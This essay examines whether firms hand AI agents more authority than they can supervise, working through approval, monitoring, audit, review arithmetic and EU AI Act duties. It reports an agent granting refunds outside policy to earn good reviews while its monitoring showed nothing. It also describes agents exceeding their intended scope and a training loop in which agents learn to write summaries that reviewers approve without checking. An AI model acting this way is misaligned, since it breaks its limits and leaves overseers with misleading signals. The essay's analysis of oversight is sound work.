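# Delegating authority to AI systems beyond institutional capacity for supervision

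## What it means to delegate authority and to supervise it

Delegating authority to an AI system means allowing it to make decisions or take actions on an organisation's behalf. Companies in finance, logistics, energy and communications are doing this with AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools or accounts, with little or no human input between steps. The organisation is still accountable for what its agents do, so it needs some way to check their decisions, correct the wrong ones and work out afterwards what happened. Organisations may be handing over decisions faster than they build the means to supervise them.

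A hypothetical payments firm uses an AI agent to settle refund claims. When a customer writes that a pair of shoes never arrived, the agent checks the courier's tracking record, the shop's terms and the customer's earlier claims, then either refunds the money or refuses. This kind of work is common. Visa processed more than 106 million disputed charges in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (*Visa launches 6 AI tools to tackle $106 million-dispute backlog*, 2026). *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes a possible shift in payments generally, from those that people explicitly order to those that agents initiate, though it puts adoption at an early stage.

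The firm can give its agent more or less authority over the same claim. It can have the agent recommend a decision and leave a clerk to decide and make the payment. It can let the agent prepare the payment but hold it until a clerk approves. Or it can let the agent pay without approval, so that a human sees the case later or never. A real firm would probably mix these, letting the agent pay small routine claims without approval and holding large or unusual ones for a clerk.

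Limiting an AI system to giving advice is often safe inside a firm, but it is less safe when the advice goes to a customer. Air Canada's chatbot, which had no power to move money, told a bereaved passenger that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a discount afterwards, under a policy that did not exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts.

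### Permission and access

Suppose the firm authorises its agent to refund undelivered goods up to a fixed limit, using an account in the payment system. If that account can also issue refunds of any size or change customers' bank details, only the agent's instructions restrict it to the refunds the firm authorised. The agent can then exceed its authority if it misreads those instructions or a fraudster persuades it to ignore them. If the payment software rejects refunds over the limit, an excess refund will fail even when the agent makes one of these mistakes.

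A system's delegated authority (what the organisation permits) can differ from its access (what its accounts and tools make possible), and access usually determines how large the worst mistake can be. A firm that supervises only permitted actions is therefore not monitoring everything the system can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) concerns outcomes far more serious than a misdirected refund, but it makes the same distinction between what a system can do and what people permit it to do. It says a system's effects depend on both, as well as on who uses it and the safeguards around it. PYMNTS reports that FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerages, warned firms in its 2026 oversight report to develop procedures for agents that may act beyond the user's intended scope.

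### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A clerk who must approve every refund has formal authority over refunds, but whether she has real authority depends on what she knows. In the paper's model, a subordinate looks for a project and proposes one to his superior, who can always overrule him. If she has not looked into the alternatives herself, overruling him means picking blindly, which could easily turn out worse, so she approves. She still has formal authority, but he has real authority, even though nobody has broken a rule and her choice is sensible given what she knows.

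The mathematics shows when she will bother to look. Let *B* be her profit from the project that suits her best, and *α* the fraction of *B* she can expect if the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead. She learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, at a cost *g*(*E*) in time and effort. The subordinate learns enough to make a proposal with probability *e*. Her expected payoff is

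*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

and she should raise *E* until the cost of a little more checking equals what it brings in, which is (1 − *αe*)*B*.

If the refund agent takes the subordinate's place and always has a recommendation ready, *e* = 1. When its choices are worth 70% of the best available to the firm, extra checking is worth 0.3*B*. When they are worth 98%, extra checking is worth 0.02*B*, one-fifteenth as much. As the system improves, its supervisor gains less by checking, and more real authority passes to the system without any carelessness on her part.

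Two other factors in the model have the same effect. A superior with many subordinates has to divide her attention among them, and she loses more control as the load grows. The sooner a decision loses its value, the less carefully she investigates, and if *α* is high enough she approves without investigating at all. A clerk who has a long queue of impatient customers and an agent that is nearly always right meets all of these conditions.

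The analogy makes AI delegation look better than it is in one respect. Aghion and Tirole find that some loss of control is good for an organisation, because a subordinate who expects his superior to leave his choices alone will work harder at finding good ones. They conclude that the best-run organisation is always somewhat overloaded, since overload makes it believable that superiors won't interfere. It's hard to see why a refund agent would search the tracking records more diligently because its clerk is busy. The firm gets cheaper and faster decisions from the agent, which may well be worth having, but it loses control without getting extra effort in return.

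Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, written at the Bank for International Settlements, argues that a system can also acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the formal sign-off. Suppose the refund agent also drafts three possible changes to the firm's refund policy each quarter and summarises the evidence for each. The manager picks one, but she doesn't see the other changes the agent could have proposed or the complaints its summary left out.

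Some of this authority may leave the firm. Park describes three levels of control. The vendor shapes the model in training, the organisation using it sets prompts and workflows, and users ask questions. The organisation can change its prompts but cannot undo the vendor's training. Park compared versions of one model before and after the training that vendors use to instil values such as honesty and harm avoidance, and found the trained version much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to. The tests used constructed scenarios, so they give little evidence of how often this matters in a working company.

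In an IBM (2026) survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of the chief information and chief technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Only 11% of all respondents said they were completely prepared for the scale of agent deployment. These are self-reports, and IBM sells products to executives with these concerns.

### Approval, monitoring and audit

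Supervision is everything an organisation does to check, correct and answer for delegated decisions. Its three forms differ mainly in when they happen. Each needs time, information, competence and the power to refuse or stop a decision, though which of these is in shortest supply usually differs between forms.

Approval is a check that an action has to pass before it takes effect. It is the only form of supervision that can prevent every consequence of a mistake, but it slows everything down because the clerk has to spend time on each case. She needs to see the tracking record itself, since an agent's summary will repeat whatever the agent got wrong. She also needs to know the refund rules and what a fraudulent claim looks like. Finally, she must be able to refuse, and if her manager judges her by cases closed per hour, she has a good reason not to refuse even when she is allowed to.

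Monitoring means watching a system while it acts, with the power to stop or correct it. The difficulty is usually information, because dashboards and alerts show only what somebody chose to include. The power to stop a system doesn't help a monitor who sees no sign of a problem. The software vendor TinyFish repeats in its newsletter an IBM vice president's account of a customer-service agent that began approving refunds outside policy. After one customer received a refund and left a good review, the agent granted refunds freely to get more good reviews. Satisfaction scores rose, and the monitoring showed no problem. The account is second-hand and gives neither the company nor the sums, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

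Audit examines decisions after the system has made them, either all of them or a sample. The auditor can work at her own pace, which makes audit much less demanding than approval when the agent works fast. But she depends entirely on records. If the firm stored only the outcome of each claim, and not the information the agent had at the time, she can see that a refund was odd but can't tell why it happened. She also needs the standing to get the agent's permissions changed, because otherwise she can only document past decisions.

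When a firm drops approval and relies on the later checks, it adopts what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation: the subordinate starts work without asking, and the superior may review it later and stop it, at a cost. She intervenes only when the loss is larger than that cost. The firm will therefore let a wrong refund stand if it is too small to be worth clawing back, even if the firm finds the error. Each such refund is trivial, but an agent can make the same small mistake many times.

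An organisation's supervisory capacity is how much of this work it can do to a stated standard with the people, tools and time it has.

### Operators, risk teams and regulators

The clerks who work alongside the refund agent are its operators, and they supervise individual claims. The firm's risk and audit teams are above them and rarely see a claim as it happens. They set the refund limits, sample past decisions and report to the board. The public regulator, outside the firm, sees even less, mostly reports and complaints, but it can fine the firm or order it to stop. Supervisors further from the decision generally have more power to intervene, but they act more slowly and know less about the details.

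Three levels may give less protection than they appear to. Aghion and Tirole model a business in which several owners share the benefit of checking one subordinate. Each owner has less to gain from checking, and under some assumptions about costs the total amount of checking falls. Under others, having more owners helps. The model applies only loosely to a risk team and a regulator, but the temptation to assume that another level has checked is familiar.

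### Complacency, bias and the ironies of automation

So far we have assumed that the supervisor is a rational person with limited time. Psychologists who study people working with automated systems have found two further problems. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less because it usually works. Automation bias is following a system's output despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A clerk who stops opening the tracking records after a few months without problems is complacent. She shows automation bias if she opens the record, sees a signature for the parcel, and approves the refund anyway because the agent recommended it.

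Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of both and explained them together in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. If the clerk checks less because checking rarely seems worthwhile, her employer could try offering a bonus for caught errors. But the bonus may do little if her other work is taking her attention, until someone relieves her of that work.

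*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the difficulty of supervising automated systems. In chemical plants and on aircraft flight decks, designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation itself makes people worse at both jobs.

Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An operator who once controlled the plant by hand but has since only watched it may have become, in effect, inexperienced. Yet he has to step in when something is wrong, which takes more skill than usual. He also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to find this out. An operator called to an emergency by an alarm doesn't have that time. She also worried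 that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. A refund clerk can usually leave a doubtful claim until tomorrow, so speed matters less to her than to a plant operator. But a clerk hired after the agent was introduced, who has never settled a claim herself, is in the same position as that next generation of operators.

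Watching the computer turned out to be no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, when the company installed the computer because it makes those decisions better than the operator can.

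She proposed several remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on simulators. Automatic alarms could monitor the process, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", although she recognized that somebody would then have to notice when the alarms failed. If a human must check the computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the human can follow, even if that is less efficient. For failures too fast for any person to handle, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

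### Four views and where they part

People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. Some think an organisation should delegate only as much authority as it can supervise to a stated standard, and take authority back where its capacity falls short. Others would focus on human supervisors, who they think could do the job if organisations gave them better information, training, manageable workloads and real power to refuse. A third group thinks AI systems should do most of the checking, because nothing else can keep up with the volume, and people should handle the cases the systems pass on. A fourth group thinks liability, existing regulation and firms' ordinary caution already keep delegation to a tolerable pace.

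They disagree first on whether delegation has outpaced supervision, which is hard to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki express the gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can control as a subtraction, but concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale. They add that a widening gap can still leave an adequate margin, while a constant gap may already be unsafe. The remaining disputes are easier to define. They concern whether people catch the errors of machines that are usually right, whether organisations stop failures before the damage spreads, and whether anyone can tie an agent's authority to supervisory capacity in practice.

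## The case for limiting delegated authority to supervisory capacity

An AI agent can settle an additional refund claim at almost no cost, but checking that claim costs as much as checking the first, because somebody has to open the tracking record and read it. People who want to limit delegated authority to supervisory capacity expect this difference in cost to lead firms to expand their agents' work without adding enough checks.

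Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes an "accountability lag" in which institutions use AI to act faster and at greater scale while their ability to govern those actions falls further behind. A firm in this position usually keeps its human reviewer, but her caseload grows until she can't examine the cases she signs. In the post's example, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna were formally responsible for every claim denial, but a claim-review system called PXDX reportedly let them deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

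The post proposes testing supervision by asking who would review the additional decisions if use of the system grew a hundredfold, who could stop the system, and who would investigate a failure and answer to the person it harmed. If the refund firm went from 10,000 claims a day to a million, its payment software would still reject every refund over the limit, since software can apply the rule to more claims without extra staff. But the firm would not have a hundred times as many clerks, investigators or people to hear appeals unless it hired them. The test shows which parts of a firm's supervision depend on volume staying low, though not that the supervision is inadequate today.

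### Approval without understanding

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes the end state in terms close to Aghion and Tirole's formal and real authority. A responsibility vacuum exists when an organisation takes a decision that nobody has both the authority to approve and the capacity to understand. The paper compares *G*, the rate at which agents generate decisions that need approval, with *H*, the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. While *G* is below *H*, the reviewer reads the work itself. When *G* is far above *H*, she relies on substitutes such as passing automated tests. Her approval looks the same in the records either way, so an auditor can't tell whether she read the work.

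They also argue that adding automated checks makes this worse, because a busy reviewer will look at the passed checks instead of the work. They say verification becomes less thorough and, past some threshold, stops affecting decisions at all. They offer no data for the threshold and say their argument doesn't depend on any.

The best field evidence comes from software, where reviewers leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer completed. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

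The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment roughly doubled for the typical reviewer. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. These changes match the argument's prediction, although the decline in human review was less complete than Romanchuk and Bondar's threshold suggests. Some reviewers may also have read the code carefully before approving it without comment.

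The same study also contains evidence against the argument. If thinner review had let through many more bad changes, developers should have reversed a larger share of changes, but that share did not rise. Developers also did not follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company may have been reviewing more than it needed to, or its automated reviewers may be good. Thinner review may also have caused problems that nobody has found yet.

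*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found mixed evidence in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-assisted work. The drop was clearer for people who operate fleets of agents, whose review rate fell from about half of pull requests in early 2024, before the agents arrived, to below 30% later.

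### Growth and competition

A firm with too few reviewers can hire more. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that this only buys time. Let *V* be the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* the reviewer time each one takes at the required depth, and *C* the reviewer time available. Proper review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

If the review load grows by a percentage every year while hiring adds a fixed number of people, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. At 30% annual growth and with no other hiring, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Naito therefore favours capping the work that enters review.

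The weak point is the assumption about hiring. A payments firm that earns a fee on every transaction can afford to hire in proportion to its volume, and under Naito's mathematics, load never overtakes capacity if capacity grows by at least the same percentage. The argument fits institutions that cannot control how much work arrives or charge enough for it. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito accepts that supervision may keep pace where an institution controls its own caseload, as when a hospital's staff use AI to help with diagnosis. The refund firm is in between, because it can't stop customers from complaining, but they can only complain about things they bought.

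Even a firm that could afford enough reviewers might not employ them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to competitors that hand over more control. They argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without human labour and thought. If AI replaces that labour, workers lose income and bargaining power, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the rules that might have slowed the process. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose the ability to direct their societies this way, even if no AI system seizes power. They doubt that closer oversight would prevent this, because AI labour would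 be too fast, large and complex for people to follow.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which computing power expands AI labour without limit while oversight remains human work. The share of activity that anyone can verify then tends to zero. This result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, so it depends on whether they hold. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques two gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, notes that this literature similarly depends on assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

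A refund firm can run short of reviewers even if none of this is true. The long-run argument adds a reason to doubt that firms will limit themselves voluntarily. If careful firms lose customers to careless ones, a limit on delegation has to apply to both.

### How much review a target requires

Whether a particular firm has delegated too much is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *a* be the agent's raw accuracy, the share of its decisions that are right before anyone corrects them. Let *r* be coverage, the share of decisions that reviewers examine, and *c* the catch rate, the share of the errors put before them that they detect. A fraction 1 − *a* of the decisions are wrong. If reviewers pick cases at random, they see a fraction *r* of those errors and catch a fraction *c* of what they see. Delivered accuracy, after correction, is therefore

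*a* + (1 − *a*)*rc*

and to reach a target *p* the firm needs coverage of at least

*r* = (*p* − *a*) / ((1 − *a*)*c*)

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives the same threshold as part of a larger theory of delegation.

Suppose the refund agent settles 10,000 claims a day and gets 97% of them right, which leaves 300 errors. The firm wants 98%, which allows 200 errors, so its reviewers have to catch 100. It employs ten reviewers, each of whom checks 120 claims a day and catches 60% of the errors in them. Together they check 1,200 claims. About 36 of those contain errors, and the reviewers catch about 22, which raises accuracy from 97% to 97.2%.

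Under the formula, the firm would need to review about 56% of claims, or 5,556 a day, which would take 47 reviewers. Ten reviewers can support about 2,160 claims a day at this standard. Someone who believes authority should match supervisory capacity would conclude that the firm has delegated more than four times as much as it should.

The answer is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Agent's raw accuracy | Catch rate | Target | Coverage needed | Reviewers needed |
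|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 60% | 98% | 56% | 47 |
| 97.5% | 60% | 98% | 33% | 28 |
| 96% | 60% | 98% | 83% | 70 |
| 97% | 40% | 98% | 83% | 70 |
| 97% | 30% | 98% | over 100% | no number is enough |
| 97% | 60% | 99% | over 100% | no number is enough |

In this example, raising raw accuracy by half a percentage point reduces the number of reviewers needed by 19, and at 98% the agent meets the target without review. A firm therefore has good reason to spend money on a better agent before spending it on checking a mediocre one. But in the last two rows, hiring more reviewers cannot solve the problem, because reviewers who catch 60% of errors can raise this agent's accuracy to 98.8% at most, even if they check everything.

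The formula also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. This matters because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by more than thirty to one. If each reviewer still catches 60% of errors but wrongly reverses one correct decision in a hundred, she fixes 18 errors and creates almost 10 per thousand claims reviewed. Even if the firm reviewed every claim, 97.8% of decisions would be correct, so it can't reach its target by reviewing more.

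### Masking

To use the formula, the firm has to know its agent's raw accuracy, which it can't learn from the final outcome of each claim alone. Azevedo uses "masking" to describe how corrected results hide the weakness of the system that produced them. In his example, an agent is right 66.7% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so the corrected results are 90% right. He divides 90 by 66.7 to get a "masking index" of 1.35, meaning the agent looks 35% more competent than it is. A manager who sees only the 90% might well let the agent handle similar work without review, where it would be wrong one time in three.

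With a strong agent the index is close to 1, but masking can still hide a decline. Suppose reviewers check every refund claim and the agent's error rate doubles from 3% to 6%. Delivered accuracy falls only from 98.8% to 97.6%, which a manager could mistake for an ordinary bad month. The reviewers now overturn twice as many decisions, which the firm will notice if somebody counts them. Azevedo advises logging results both before and after correction, and basing the agent's authority on the uncorrected results.

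Minimal Oversight is a theoretical paper by an independent researcher, who tested his theory mainly on simulations built from the same assumptions as his formulas. In those simulations, a policy that relied on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority. This result confirms that the theory is internally consistent, but it is little evidence of how often real managers make the mistake. His only more realistic test used a reconstructed software workflow of 2,400 items. The basic point about masking needs less support because it follows from the definition of a corrected result.

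### Queues

Reviewers also need slack. Take the simplest model of a queue, in which claims reach one reviewer at random moments, at an average of *λ* an hour, and she can complete *μ* an hour, with some reviews much longer than others. The mean time from a claim's arrival to her decision is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

hours. At 20 reviews an hour she gets through 120 in six hours. If 16 claims an hour arrive, a claim takes 15 minutes on average, including the review itself. If 19 arrive, it takes an hour. Three more claims an hour have quadrupled the delay, and at 20 the queue grows without limit. A firm that wanted to keep its reviewers at 80% load would need 58 of them to do the work that 47 can do only by working flat out.

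*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies the same kind of model to cases that agents refer to human operators. Referring more cases lengthens the wait, steeply when the operators are already near full load. Once the wait is longer than the period in which someone can easily undo the action, the referral comes too late to help. The designer of an approval system therefore has to set the referral rules and the number of staff together.

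Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, add that how long tasks wait depends on how much task times vary as well as on their average. In their main example, doing a task by hand takes about an hour. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes the check and comes back as long repair work. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours. But unless the team is already fairly busy, tasks wait longer than before because they get held up behind long repairs. With one task arriving every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of about 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI, an increase that a manager who measures only the average time per task would miss.

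### Audit samples and stopping times

Reviewing a sample afterwards avoids the queue, and it works well for common errors. If a fraction *q* of decisions are wrong, the chance that an auditor sees no error in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*)

At the refund agent's overall error rate of 3%, an auditor needs to check 99 cases to have a good chance of seeing at least one error. For a rarer error that affects 0.1% of claims, she needs about 2,995. At 120 cases a day, this takes her 25 days, during which the agent makes about 250 more errors of the same kind. If she recognises only 60% of the errors she reviews, she needs about 5,000 cases. Seeing the error once is still far from enough to estimate how common it is.

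Audit is therefore a poor defence against an agent that goes wrong quickly. For that, the firm can put a bound on its loss:

loss ≤ loss per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

Ten thousand claims a day is about seven a minute. If a fault made the agent pay $50 on every claim regardless of merit, the firm would lose up to about $350 a minute. If staff needed an hour to notice, 25 minutes to agree on what to do and five minutes to disable the account, the loss could reach about $31,000. A firm that could tolerate losing only $10,000 would have to complete all three steps in under half an hour or cap the agent's payments at about $110 a minute. Losses can mount much faster in other businesses. In 2012 faulty software cost the US broker Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in about 45 minutes.

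The $50 is only a guess unless the payment software enforces it as a limit. The bound doesn't help when a single action does all the damage, such as an irreversible transfer. Only prior approval or a hard limit in the software protects against that.

### Where the arithmetic is too simple

Reviewers can concentrate on the cases most likely to contain errors. Suppose the firm can identify a fifth of its claims that contain four-fifths of the errors, perhaps by checking whether the parcel went to a new address or the customer has claimed before. The error rate in these 2,000 claims is 12%, so each review catches four times as many errors as a random one. The firm can then reach its target with about 1,390 reviews a day and 12 reviewers instead of 47. Its present ten reviewers would get it to almost 97.9%. This is the most serious problem with using the simple formula to decide how much a firm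 may delegate, because a firm that seems to have far too few reviewers under random review can have nearly enough under targeted review.

Targeting depends on knowing where the errors are. Reviewers who see only the suspicious claims will never discover a new kind of error among the others, and they can't determine the agent's overall accuracy from what they find. The firm therefore still needs a random sample alongside the targeted one, though a much smaller one than the formula suggests.

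Some errors also do more harm than others. The formula counts a wrong $20 refund and a wrong $5,000 refund as one error each, so a firm could meet its 98% target even if the remaining 2% accounted for most of the money it refunds. The firm can count dollars instead of claims, which usually concentrates review on a few large cases, so it needs fewer reviewers. This is harder when the harm isn't financial. If the agent refuses an honest customer a $20 refund, she loses the money and perhaps her trust in the firm, and somebody has to decide what the lost trust is worth.

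Both of these corrections favour the firm, but the formula also treats the catch rate as fixed, and correcting that counts against the firm. If the ten reviewers double their pace to 240 claims a day and their catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, they catch exactly as many errors as before. Coverage still rises from 12% to 24%, so a report on coverage would show that supervision had doubled. At least one field has fairly good evidence that haste lowers quality. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut their hours per application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid. Measured catch rates for AI systems' errors bear on a separate question, whether machines should do the checking.

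Reviewers may check less even if they never tire. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model a rational reviewer examines a draft only if its probability of error exceeds

*θ* / (*κK*)

where *θ* is the cost of the delay that a unit of her time imposes on everything else in the queue, *K* the loss from a missed error, and *κ* the rate at which checking reduces the risk. A busier queue raises *θ*, and with it the level of risk she lets through. In one of their examples the mix of drafts becomes riskier, the queue gets longer, and the threshold rises from about 11% to about 33%. She now passes drafts with a one-in-four chance of error without looking. The authors derive this from a model and did not observe it in a workplace, but it means that a bad day for the agent could also be a bad day for its supervision.

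Fatigue would add to this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, possibly long before any failure reveals it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats each referral to a person as using up some of a limited stock of attention. On this view, a cautious agent that refers every trivial case can make its reviewer less likely to stop a dangerous one.

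The firm must also decide what to do with the claims it takes back from the agent. If ten reviewers can support 2,160 claims a day, 7,840 remain. Suppose a clerk can settle 60 a day by hand. The firm would need 131 clerks to settle the rest, compared with 37 more reviewers to supervise the agent properly under random review, and customers would also be worse off if the clerks were right less than 98% of the time. According to Bartolucci and Vivo, AI relieves an overloaded team only if people spend less time on review and later repairs than they would need to do the work themselves. Where that is true, withdrawing authority from the agent increases the demand for human attention, which was already scarce.

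The case for a limit is therefore strongest where a firm can decline the extra work, or delay it without much harm, and where a mistake costs far more than a wrong refund. A bank, for example, can open fewer automated trading positions. The refund firm owes every customer an answer, so it will probably do better to hire, target its reviews and improve the agent than to limit the agent to 2,160 claims.

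## The case for making human oversight effective

The refund firm needed 47 reviewers because each reviewer caught only 60% of the errors they saw. If each caught 80%, 35 would be enough. Some researchers think improvements like this are possible because human oversight tends to fail for ordinary reasons, such as missing information, an excessive caseload or a bonus that depends on approving decisions. They think the firm should redesign the reviewer's job before it takes authority away from the agent or has another machine do the checking.

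### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts a version of this view into law by imposing duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A system that ranked a firm's job applicants would be covered, but the same firm's refund agent probably would not.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers (the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias). For remote biometric identification, the deployer (the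 organisation using the system) may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the Act allows exceptions for policing and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

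Neither article sets a catch rate or a maximum caseload. They require a minimum number of reviewers only for biometric identification, where the minimum is two, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Courts may have to decide whether a well-trained reviewer with ten times as many cases as she can read counts as effective oversight. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, some compliance teams point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26.

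These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. It will therefore be some time before anyone can tell whether the duties improve oversight.

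### What a reviewer needs

Article 14 doesn't define effective oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a definition based on its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably prevent a harm only if some action open to her would prevent it (causal power), she knows about the risk and the action (epistemic access), she can carry the action out (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions). Under their definition, oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets all four conditions, each to the degree the situation demands.

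The definition is most useful for working out why a particular reviewer fails. The refund clerk lacks causal power if the payment goes out before her refusal registers. She lacks epistemic access if she sees only the agent's summary of the tracking record. Self-control here means the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which takes attention. A job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander fails this condition, no matter how disciplined the clerk is.

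An honest reviewer can still lack fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the hiring system. Her duties conflict if she can only correct it by inviting people who look weaker on paper. Measures that help meet one condition for effective oversight can also undermine another. For example, a clerk who has to write a report whenever she overrules the agent may pay closer attention, but she may also approve claims she doubts because she can't explain her doubts well enough.

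Sterz and colleagues find the first three conditions in the AI Act but little about intentions, apart from the incentive that large fines create. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about oversight interfaces, suggests that more satisfying work could encourage good intentions, but that designers may not be able to stop someone with conflicting interests from doing the job badly. Employers have more influence over reviewers' intentions than designers do, because they choose the reviewers and decide what to reward.

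On this account, the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible. A clerk who had no access to the tracking record is not responsible for missing what it showed, even if the log records her approval. The same is true of the reviewer in Romanchuk and Bondar's responsibility vacuum, who signs off on work she lacks the capacity to understand.

Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each condition is enough, so a firm can fairly easily call its oversight effective unless somebody measures the results.

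### Whether overseeing weakens the overseer

A reviewer who meets all four conditions on her first day may not meet them a year later. Bainbridge worried that plant operators would lose the skill to take over from a machine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents also erodes people's ability to judge them.

Supervising an AI agent takes more work than checking a credit score, which is a single number. The supervisor has to follow the agent's plan, its choice of tools and its intermediate results, and approve individual steps, often while trying to get her own work done. After enough approval requests, she stops reading them closely and turns to shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code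 was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts save effort, but they also give supervisors less practice at the analysis they skip, and beginners may never learn to do it.

The evidence for a lasting decline in skill is limited. Much of it comes from people who used AI to do their own work, such as students, and some of it is self-reported. One study, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as initial evidence, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people had handed over the task itself, whereas a refund clerk who spends her day checking an agent's decisions against tracking records still practises much of hers. The argument that skills decline is more convincing for people who both use and supervise an agent, which is the paper's focus.

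Training could make the problem worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by how users respond. Suppose the refund agent's vendor retrains it on the clerks' approvals. A tired clerk approves a short, confident summary more readily than a long one that mentions doubts, so the next version of the agent writes shorter, more confident summaries. These are easier for her to approve without thinking, and the vendor collects more of the same approvals. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever approval, which the vendor measures, is not a reliable sign of a correct refund, which the vendor wants.

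Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop. They have evidence for some of its parts, such as users preferring models that flatter them, but not for the whole loop. A vendor can interrupt it by independently checking whether approvals were right before training on them.

### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues collect more than twenty remedies from earlier research and add a few of their own, but they don't think any single remedy is sufficient.

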